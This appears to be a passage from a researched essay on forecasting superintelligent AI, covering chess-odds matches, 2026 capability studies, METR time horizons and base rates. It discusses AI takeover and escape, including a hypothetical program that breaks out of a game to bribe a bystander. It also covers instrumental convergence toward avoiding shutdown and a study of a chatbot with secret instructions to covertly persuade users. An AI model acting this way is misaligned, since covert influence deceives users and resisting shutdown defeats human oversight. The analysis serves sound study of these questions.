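The engine played without a rook in both blitz and slow games, performing at a rating of 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games. Extra thinking time was thus worth almost 600 points to the humans, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 for a gap of this kind. The top grandmasters in the blitz games had an average rating of 2714, and the engine scored 75% against them. At a rating of 2321, it would be expected to score about 9%. That figure is approximate because blitz and slow ratings are not strictly comparable, but the extra time still turned the engine from a clear favourite into a heavy underdog.

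With a large enough handicap, the chess engine Leela Chess Zero loses to human players at any speed. When the project launched a version that starts without its queen, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put its strength at about 1800 on the Lichess website's scale, which many club players exceed. Leela Chess Zero (2026) reported that Kacper Drozdowski, a strong international master, had convincingly beaten a version that starts without both knights, in test games with three minutes per player plus one second per move.

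A chess engine that starts a game a piece down relies on its opponent's mistakes to win. The grandmaster Sadler explains that in such games the best moves matter much less than creating and keeping tension, and that the engine often has to accept an even worse position, for example by giving up more pawns, to get winning chances. A hurried opponent makes many more mistakes than a patient grandmaster, and no amount of skill would beat an opponent who made none.

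Engines can also overcome larger handicaps than they once could. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon played a rapid match against Komodo, then one of the top engines, which started each game without a knight. *Knight Slays Dragon*, his account of the match, reports that he lost the first game through a terrible blunder but won the match convincingly. By December 2024, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (lkaufman, 2024) reported that nobody had managed even a level score against Leela's knight-odds version at any time limit. The Leela Chess Zero project attributes much of the improvement to a network trained specially for odds games. Smerdon's victory was therefore no longer a good guide to how far skill can make up for a missing knight, less than five years after the match.

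Unlike a chess engine, an AI that starts with few resources might also earn or steal more before any conflict begins. On the other hand, people can switch off a server, which has no equivalent in chess. So the number of rating points a knight is worth does not apply outside chess. But a more skilful side can probably still overcome a serious shortage of resources against opponents who have little time to think, and that advantage probably shrinks quickly when they have more time.

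### The dispute over intelligence and power

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the returns to intelligence to be very high, and their best evidence is our own species. Humans are weak and slow for animals of our size, and the first of them had no factories or money. Their intelligence let them make tools, then better tools, until they dominated every other large animal. On this view, an intelligent enough agent that starts with few resources will acquire whatever it lacks.

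People with brains much like ours used stone tools for most of their history, and a genius among them was probably not much more powerful than her neighbours. Human power grew mainly as large populations built up knowledge by trial and error over many generations. Individual intelligence was necessary for that growth but far from sufficient. This history offers less reassurance about AI than it might seem to, because an AI trained on human writing starts with much of the accumulated knowledge, and whoever runs it can make thousands of copies, though it starts without humanity's land, factories or legal rights.

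In November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued for much lower returns to intelligence in one area, long-term planning. Their essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, distinguishes AI systems that pursue short-term goals, such as writing a program, from systems that plan over years. To take over, the long-term systems would have to beat people assisted by short-term ones. Barak and Edelman doubted that this would happen, because they thought the world was too chaotic for extra foresight to help much, and people could get superhuman skills from their tools while keeping the strategy for themselves. They also noted that successful leaders tend to be cleverer than average but far from the cleverest people.

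But a planner can steer events without much foresight if it adjusts its plan often enough, and people who must read and approve every suggestion slow their own side down. The defence also assumes that the short-term tools are about as capable as the planner and reliably serve their users. The essay offers little answer to the possibility that an AI could do ordinary work far faster than people can.

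In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed thinking in economic terms about the "marginal returns to intelligence". He listed the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, constraints from humans, and physical laws as limits on those returns. He still thought that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, a speed-up of about ten times. He also expected intelligence to find ways around many of the limits over time.

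But Amodei was mostly estimating the returns for people who follow the rules. A new medicine needs clinical trials and a regulator's approval, which account for much of the delay, while someone designing a weapon needs neither. The same scientific ability could therefore bring higher returns to a harmful project than to a beneficial one, although the weapon's designer still has to obtain materials and avoid attention.

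The fourth position separates capability from power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that we should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A system can be extremely capable and still have no bank account, no access to machinery and no authority to act. They would focus on limiting the power people give to AI. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

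Capability and power are different, but capability tends to lead to power. People give capable systems more authority to get the most use out of them, and a company that insists on approving every action may lose business to one that does not. Some capabilities also give an AI access directly, such as the ability to break into computer networks. Whether a gap between capability and power will last depends on competition and security, so the distinction alone cannot settle the question.

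### Measured advantages in 2026

Several studies in 2026 measured what AI could achieve in particular tasks. In theoretical physics its advantage was very large, at least for calculations. *TheoPhysEval* (Ramesh Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across the field. A world expert could typically do one in about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring areas would take much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working without hints but with web search and the ability to write programs, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 each. In several cases the researchers first marked it wrong and then discovered that the specialist had made the mistake. Without web search, it got 46 right.

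All these problems have definite answers that known techniques can reach. Ramesh Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, and point out that a physicist must choose a theory and find a good question about it before starting such a calculation. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and when asked to propose problems, they dwell on details that a human might find dull. They offer this as an explanation for why AI agents haven't made breakthroughs in theoretical physics, but they acknowledge that they cannot quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

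In medicine, AI also had a big lead over the doctors it faced. Microsoft tested MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents like a panel of physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the test, which is more realistic than a written exam because whoever takes it must ask questions and order examinations step by step before settling on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes the version of the study that *Science* published in October 2026. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right in 36%. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%, so the lead fell from 47 percentage points to 33.

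The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. Specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard, and the study included neither, according to a Ukrainian report on it (Sizov, 2026). Without reference materials, the physicians scored 22% (Blanco, *MAI-DxO de Microsoft*, 2026), so books and the internet added 14 points to their accuracy without making them more intelligent. The cases were also simulated and did not show whether patients would do better (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

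Persuasion is a harder case because the results depend so much on the setting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 8.2 points further than members of the public did.

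In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. This is evidence against the general idea behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, though it doesn't quite contradict the prediction as worded. The AI clearly outperformed trained humans, but the humans worked alone, and giving up to £1 to a good cause is hardly acting against one's own interests.

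Most of the AI's lead seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted how far people's views moved, and accurate claims had about the same effect as inaccurate ones. So the experiment is good evidence that producing text quickly helps a persuader in a long written exchange, and much weaker evidence that the AI had found better arguments. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

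Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who had not agreed to a long conversation about politics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave it to 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used the ordinary version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

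The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions are spread), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, that would mean a shift of about 1 percentage point for the covert version and 21 for the open conversation. Lack of skill does not explain the difference, because in a separate survey both models behind the chatbot moved opinion by more than half a standard deviation when they could argue openly.

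Two obstacles together account for the tenfold gap. The first was getting the subject into the conversation. Universal basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Adjusting for those people doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068, which is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The second obstacle is probably that passing remarks are not very persuasive. A typical covert conversation included about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

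A company could make its chatbot push harder, but users would be more likely to notice. People rated even the restrained version as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. The chatbot's influence was limited by how much attention users gave it, which it could not simply increase.

AI did less well at inventing ways to train AI. Current agents can do the engineering in AI research but struggle with other critical parts of it. The AI company Prime Intellect gave several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the task of improving AI training, with no access to the internet. The models differed widely in the experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked best all resembled published ones.

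### Do checkable answers explain the pattern?

AI's strengths seem to depend only partly on whether someone can check the answer. Checkable answers let developers train a model by rewarding it for being right, which is consistent with the physics and diagnosis results. But AI agents have struggled to invent new training methods, even though anyone with enough computing power can run one and measure the improvement. AI also beat world champions at persuasion, where there is no correct answer to check against.

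A more important factor may be how easily a system can check, while it is working, whether it is on the right track. A program can test a physics calculation in minutes. A training experiment is expensive and its result is noisy, so a model cannot try many ideas and may misread the results. AI's proofs of famous open conjectures in mathematics also fit this explanation, because software can check a proof line by line, and they suggest that originality as such is not the obstacle. Open persuasion still does not fit well, since an AI gets only hints from the other person's replies. It seems to have won there because it already had a great deal of relevant material in memory and could deliver it faster than any human.

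This explanation is only tentative, because the studies used different models and measures. But "more intelligence brings more power" is too coarse to predict their results. GPT-6 Astra got nearly full marks on the physics calculations, while the covert chatbot gained about one percentage point from eight weeks of access to more than a thousand people.

### Why present results give only a lower bound

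An AI's success at a task shows that the result is achievable with current technology, but a failure shows only that one system failed with the tools, instructions and budget it had. The best performance so far is therefore a lower bound on what is possible, and we can't infer from it alone how much higher the ceiling is. Even a high score can leave this unclear when it is close to the test's maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 49 out of 50 on one test, and would have scored about the same whether the calculations were near the limit of its ability or well within it.

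For this reason, the poor results on training methods are weak evidence about a superintelligence. The tie between debaters and an AI limited to human speed is also weak evidence, since a later model might choose its 50 words better. Smerdon's match against Komodo suggests that such results may not last.

The lower bound applies only to performance under the same conditions. A later system could be more capable and still achieve less, because a trick that works on people today may stop working once they have heard of it, and a defender may have a better AI next year.

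Evidence about an obstacle applies better to more intelligent AI when the obstacle lies outside the AI. A much cleverer chatbot than the one Velez and colleagues built would probably be more persuasive when it had a chance to discuss politics, and it might be better at creating those chances. But its users would still mostly want help with recipes and spreadsheets, and they could still leave if it kept bringing up politics. So someone who argues that a superintelligence would quietly sway a whole electorate has to explain how it would get enough of people's attention, as well as how persuasive it would then be.

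## What can be known in advance about a system smarter than its forecasters

People already make reliable predictions about systems that outperform them. A beginner playing against a chess engine can't predict its 20th move but knows that the engine will win. Vinge's "opaque wall across the future" seems to suggest that people can know nothing about a mind greater than their own. If that were true, nobody could say whether a superintelligence would achieve a given goal or fail.

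### Predicting the result without the moves

Under Vingean uncertainty, a forecaster cannot predict a smarter agent's actions but can predict that it will reach its goal. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making the same moves. To build a better player than themselves, its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves. But they could be more confident that it would win as they made it stronger.

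The entry's principle applies to what people can predict unaided in the time they have. A reader's comment under the entry objects that a person could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and get every move right. In theory they could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone checking one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

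A novice can forecast the result of a game against the engine much better than the moves that produce it, because their confidence about the result comes from knowing how the engine chooses its moves. Suppose the novice sees 20 legal moves for the engine and, having no idea which is best, gives each a probability of 5%. They would make the same forecast for a player that picks among those 20 moves at random, but they should expect to lose to the engine and have a good chance against the random player. A strange move from the engine probably has some merit that the novice has missed, while one from the random player is probably a blunder.

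### Three conditions

This kind of prediction needs a known goal, a known large advantage, and a position from which winning is possible.

Suppose the engine's owner has secretly set it to lose as quickly as it can. A spectator who assumes it is set to win will predict the wrong result, and a stronger engine makes the mistake worse, because it is better at losing. A spectator who knows only that the engine is very good at something can't predict the result.

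How confidently we can predict that the stronger player will win also depends on the size of its advantage. Under the chess rating formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score 99% of the available points. A player rated 100 points higher should score 64%, and equally rated players should score 50% each, however strong they are. We know the size of a chess engine's advantage only because engines have played so many games. We have no such record for a superintelligence, and its advantage in a lawsuit or a war could be much smaller than its advantage at chess.

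Finally, even the most skilled player cannot win from a hopeless position, such as a lone king against a queen. Anyone can count the pieces on a board, but outside games people often disagree about whether the position is winnable. Someone who predicts that a superintelligence will reverse ageing within a year, because it will be extremely clever and will want to, has addressed its goal and its advantage in intelligence but has only assumed that a year is enough.

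Vingean uncertainty therefore does not show that a superintelligence could achieve X. A forecaster needs an independent reason to believe that X is achievable.

### Rich and closed domains

How much people can foresee also depends on the setting. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot foresee the strategies it might use. Greater intelligence is the classic cause, but an agent less capable than a human overall can still surprise people by searching options that humans find hard to explore. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things describe cases like this, so a surprising action is weak evidence of superior intelligence.

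In a closed domain with few possibilities, even a much smarter agent can't do anything unforeseen. Tic-tac-toe is so small that a person can learn every line that matters. Chess is far richer, yet AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess in 2017 without studying human games, rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. Experts can follow most of its moves. Some methods, such as controlling the centre and protecting the king, work well whoever is playing. Engineering is probably similar in some respects. A superintelligence running factories would still need a source of energy and a way to carry it to the machines, even if its equipment were much better than ours.

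But every game is played in the real world, which is much richer than any game. Arbital describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe program that alters its own transistors to form a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent in the face. The example is silly, but it shows that a proof about the game does not cover everything the machine playing it could do. Similarly, if engineers prove that no message can pass through a particular connection in a data centre, the proof does not cover the staff, the power supply or a connection they have forgotten.

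An agent has *strong* cognitive uncontainability when it uses facts that people do not have, so that they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might understand running cold river water over the walls, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

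This is a good reason to distrust the step from "I can't think of a way" to "there is no way". But if someone also showed the eleventh-century householder a sketch of a machine that cools the house forever without any source of power, the householder could not tell that this machine is impossible and the air conditioner is not. Ignorance of the relevant facts makes people accept false possibilities as well as miss real ones.

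### Brooks's objection

The second mistake is the main concern of roboticist Rodney Brooks's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). Brooks imagines giving Isaac Newton an iPhone that shows moving pictures, plays church music and displays Newton's own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton could not explain how it worked. Knowing nothing about batteries, he might well suppose that it would work forever, as a prism does. He might also suppose that a device able to produce light without fire could turn lead into gold.

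Brooks thinks we are in Newton's position with any imagined technology far enough beyond our own. We do not know its limits, so we talk as though it had none, and then nothing anyone says about it can be falsified. When he doubted that people should fear artificial general intelligence, others told him he did not understand how powerful it would be, which he says is not an argument.

He misjudged the technology itself. He wrote that AI research was mostly stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense as 50 years earlier, and models have since gone far past the examples he gave, such as answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. But his objection to the argument does not depend on that assessment. The claim that AI will be very powerful gives no more information about a particular X in 2026 than it did in 2017.

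Brooks goes too far in saying that such arguments can never be refuted. "An AI will break this cipher by calculation before 2030" is a claim about a very advanced system, and it can turn out to be false. But if the person who made the claim would respond to any failure by saying that a slightly smarter AI would have succeeded, they are no longer making a prediction, because no failure could count against it.

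### Testing the argument on opposite outcomes

There is a simple way to check whether "it would find a way" is doing any work. Keep the argument and replace the outcome with its opposite. Suppose someone says that a superintelligence would be able to break every code, because it would be so much cleverer than the people who designed them. It would also be much cleverer than the people who try to break codes, so by the same reasoning it could make a code that nobody can break. These outcomes cannot both be true. If the argument is just as available for one as for the other, then

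likelihood ratio = P(argument, if it can break every code) / P(argument, if it can make an unbreakable one) = 1

and the argument leaves the odds between the two where they were.

Whether a future AI could break every code depends on how codes work, and can't be settled by appealing to the AI's intelligence. A one-time pad is a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it. If the key stays secret, no attacker, however clever, can break the cipher by calculation, because for every possible message of that length there is a key that would produce the same coded text.

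The test is limited because an argument can leave the odds between two opposites unchanged and still raise the probability of both, at the expense of something in between. For example, a person might give a 20% chance to AI making the world far better, 20% to a catastrophe and 60% to moderate change. They then hear an argument that AI will be extremely powerful, and judge its evidence three times as probable under either extreme as under moderate change. Tripling the weights of the two extremes makes all three weights 60, so each outcome now has a one-in-three chance. The probability of catastrophe has risen from 20% to 33%, even though the argument did not favour it over the good outcome. This happens only because the evidence would have been harder to find if change were going to be moderate. The bare claim that "it would find a way" is as easy to make in that case as in the other two,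 so it should not change the probabilities.

### Goals break the symmetry

A fair reply is that a superintelligence would not be indifferent between X and its opposite. If it wants to read people's messages, it will use its intelligence to look for ways to break codes. The chess prediction works the same way. A chess engine's skill supports "it will win" over "it will lose" because we know it is playing to win.

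Once the reply is in place, however, the assumption about goals carries most of the argument. Let p be the probability that the system aims at X, w the probability that it succeeds if it does, and v the probability that X happens anyway. Then

P(X) = p × w + (1 − p) × v

If w is 0.95 and v is 0.01, the probability of X is about 86% when p is 0.9 and about 10% when p is 0.1. Changing w has less effect. With p at 0.1, raising w from 0.90 to 0.99 only raises the probability from 9.9% to 10.8%. Two people can therefore agree completely about how capable the system would be and still give probabilities of X that differ by a factor of about eight, because they disagree about what it would want.

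Defenders can try a weaker assumption. Money, energy and not being switched off are useful for a very wide range of goals, so a capable system might pursue them whatever it ultimately wanted. This idea, called instrumental convergence, removes the need to know the exact goal and makes some behaviour more predictable than the symmetry between opposites suggests. But it still assumes something about the system's goals, and it applies much better to a system with open-ended aims than to one that wants to finish a small job and stop, or one that cares about staying within its instructions. It also predicts general behaviour, such as gathering resources, rather than any particular X.

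Knowing the goals of two opposing superintelligences isn't enough to predict which will succeed. If one is trying to break into a network and an equally capable one is defending it, "it would find a way" applies equally to both. The result then depends on whether the network is easier to attack or defend.

### What forecasters can know

Forecasters can support some claims about a future AI system much better than others. The table lists claims roughly from the best supported to the least.

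| Kind of claim | Example | What it rests on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical law | No AI will send a message faster than light | A long record of experiments | Our understanding of the law is wrong |
| Behaviour that a stated goal implies | An engine playing to win will not give away its queen for nothing | Knowledge of the goal | The system's real goal is different |
| Trend in average performance | Next year's models will complete longer programming tasks | Past measurements | The trend bends, or the measure stops working |
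| Specific ability by a date | A model will design a useful new safety test by June | Mostly judgement | The ability needs something that the average does not measure |

Physical laws leave most disputed outcomes open, and knowledge of goals is hard to get. Forecasters therefore rely heavily on trends.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, with six runs at each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

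chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human one hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, though the name misleads people into thinking that the agent works for two hours. The agent usually finishes much faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also does not show that the agent can replace an employee for two hours, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the human times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of someone who already knows the project.

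On this measure, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours later that year, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, too few of which were hard enough.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November. It includes tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

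The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual horizon figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

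Measurements of how long tasks take humans are scarcest for the longest tasks, where they now matter most. METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January. The enlarged set included 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long, but METR had measured human times for only five of those.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 models and a more flexible curve to convert the time a task takes a human into its difficulty for an AI. On that curve, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a steady rate would seem to advance quickly through the first range and slow down in the second.

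### What the trend missed

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made a forecast that shows both the usefulness and the weakness of extrapolating a trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) explains how she reached it. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

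Within weeks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Going from 5 to 12 hours takes about 1.3 doublings, or nearly eight months on the old trend, but the two models came out two and a half months apart. The new estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and it did not refute a forecast about December. But Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too low. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if it was still possible to measure.

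Others had made the opposite mistake a few months earlier by overestimating progress. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. Horizons were still doubling faster, about every 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

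A trend can't be used to predict when its causes will change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested each curve on results later than the data used to fit it. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best description was a pair of separate straight lines, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Someone who extended the older line in early 2024 could not have predicted the change from the graph. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, so even a correct forecast of the break would have been wrong about some abilities.

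Trends can also stop. Brooks used to show sponsors how much music an iPod costing up to $400 could hold, which rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. If that had kept doubling every year, it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The top iPhone that year had 256, partly because few people had any use for more once their whole music library fitted. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, put growth in AI time horizons at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again, but not stop, in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of computing budgets. That could still happen, but the evidence from inside one company so far suggests otherwise.

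### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4.

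METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the main cause. Without human help, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

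Outsiders cannot fully check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgement to an unusual degree. METR has tested models for years and took no payment for this work, so its conclusion deserves more weight than an anonymous claim, but less than it would if the data were published with it.

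The result surprised well-informed people, though not Mowshowitz. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Progress in 2025 had fallen short of the fastest path Greenblatt considered plausible, but in 2026 it exceeded his estimate.

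Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour a doubling in the rate of AI progress would imply. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If each contributed half of the old rate, and compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve three times as fast (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold gain takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises it to perhaps ten because the easiest improvements are made first.

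If the acceleration compounds, she adds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. This is a much bigger inference than the previous calculation, because METR measured a change in speed over one year at one company, and the extrapolation assumes that the speed will keep rising as ideas get harder to find. It is still a better argument than "it would find a way", because it can be shown to be wrong. If the index were growing at its old rate again by next autumn, everyone could see that the extrapolation had failed.

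### From averages to particular abilities

Average performance can rise steadily without showing which tasks a model can do. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nobody could have predicted from the horizon alone which tasks would fall into which group.

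The scale also becomes harder to interpret for longer tasks. Cotra notes that people almost always divide a year-long software project into parts that take days or weeks, so an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies managing others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. METR's measure can show AI approaching the longest work that people do, but it can't measure how far a superintelligence could go beyond that, because tasks that no human can do have no human completion time.

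Forecasts of specific abilities therefore need evidence about those abilities. Newsroom America reports that in one task from METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody could have predicted either result from a graph of how long programming tasks take.

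## Base rates and the choice of comparison class

When forecasters can't extrapolate a trend to the event in question, they often look for similar past events and count how often they happened. That frequency is the base rate, and the set of past cases is the comparison class. Suppose 5 in every 100 drivers in a city have an accident each year. An insurer that knows only that a new customer lives there should start from a prior of 5%. If the insurer learns that the customer is 18, it can switch to a class of young drivers, which has a higher rate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that the choice of data might change such an estimate by about 20%, a difference an insurer can tolerate.

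Even an unprecedented event belongs to many comparison classes. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, pointed out that a Greek exit would still be a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency. Each of these classes has its own base rate, and the event itself doesn't determine which one is right.

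A small change to the boundary of a comparison class can reverse the result. One example is cryonics, which means freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them later. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, in *Meta question here*, notes that cryonics looks hopeless among things people have believed would let them live for more than 200 years, but does better among medical interventions with an accepted scientific theory behind them, such as heart transplants.

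The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), suggested looking at several reference classes. If their statistics roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they differ, the forecaster has more thinking to do. The statistics for a catastrophe caused by AI differ enormously from one class to another.

### Four classes for an AI catastrophe

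The least alarming comparison class is past predictions of doom. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes a LessWrong user, taw, who grouped the idea of an intelligence explosion with beliefs that a new world is coming, good or evil, and put the success rate of such beliefs at 0%.

The 0% success rate of past prophecies of human extinction is less informative than it looks. If one had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so people who count such prophecies will find a rate of 0% however dangerous the world is. Lesser disasters leave witnesses, and the record of predicting them is mixed. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs destroying cities in a 1914 novel, 31 years before Hiroshima. Grouping everyone who predicts extinction into one class also ignores their reasons. That class is a fair source for a prior when somebody's prediction rests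 on a feeling, but a poor one when they offer a mechanism that others can check.

Yudkowsky had written on a mailing list that no past situation was similar enough to AI to give a base rate for its arrival. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, the economist Robin Hanson (2005) replied that one could look at other events that people had predicted and called unprecedented. The claim of uniqueness would then define the comparison class. But somebody would have to decide which past events really were unprecedented before counting them.

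New technologies are perhaps the most natural class, since AI is one. Suppose people have feared that 20 past inventions might end humanity, and none did. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule, then gives the next such invention a 1/22, or 4.5%, chance of doing so. Someone who counts only five such inventions gets 14%, and someone who counts 100 gets 1%, so the estimate depends mostly on which inventions are counted. Also, none of those inventions could make plans of its own. Counting the deaths that AI has caused so far is no better. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, this would probably produce a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems, not the ones people are worried about.

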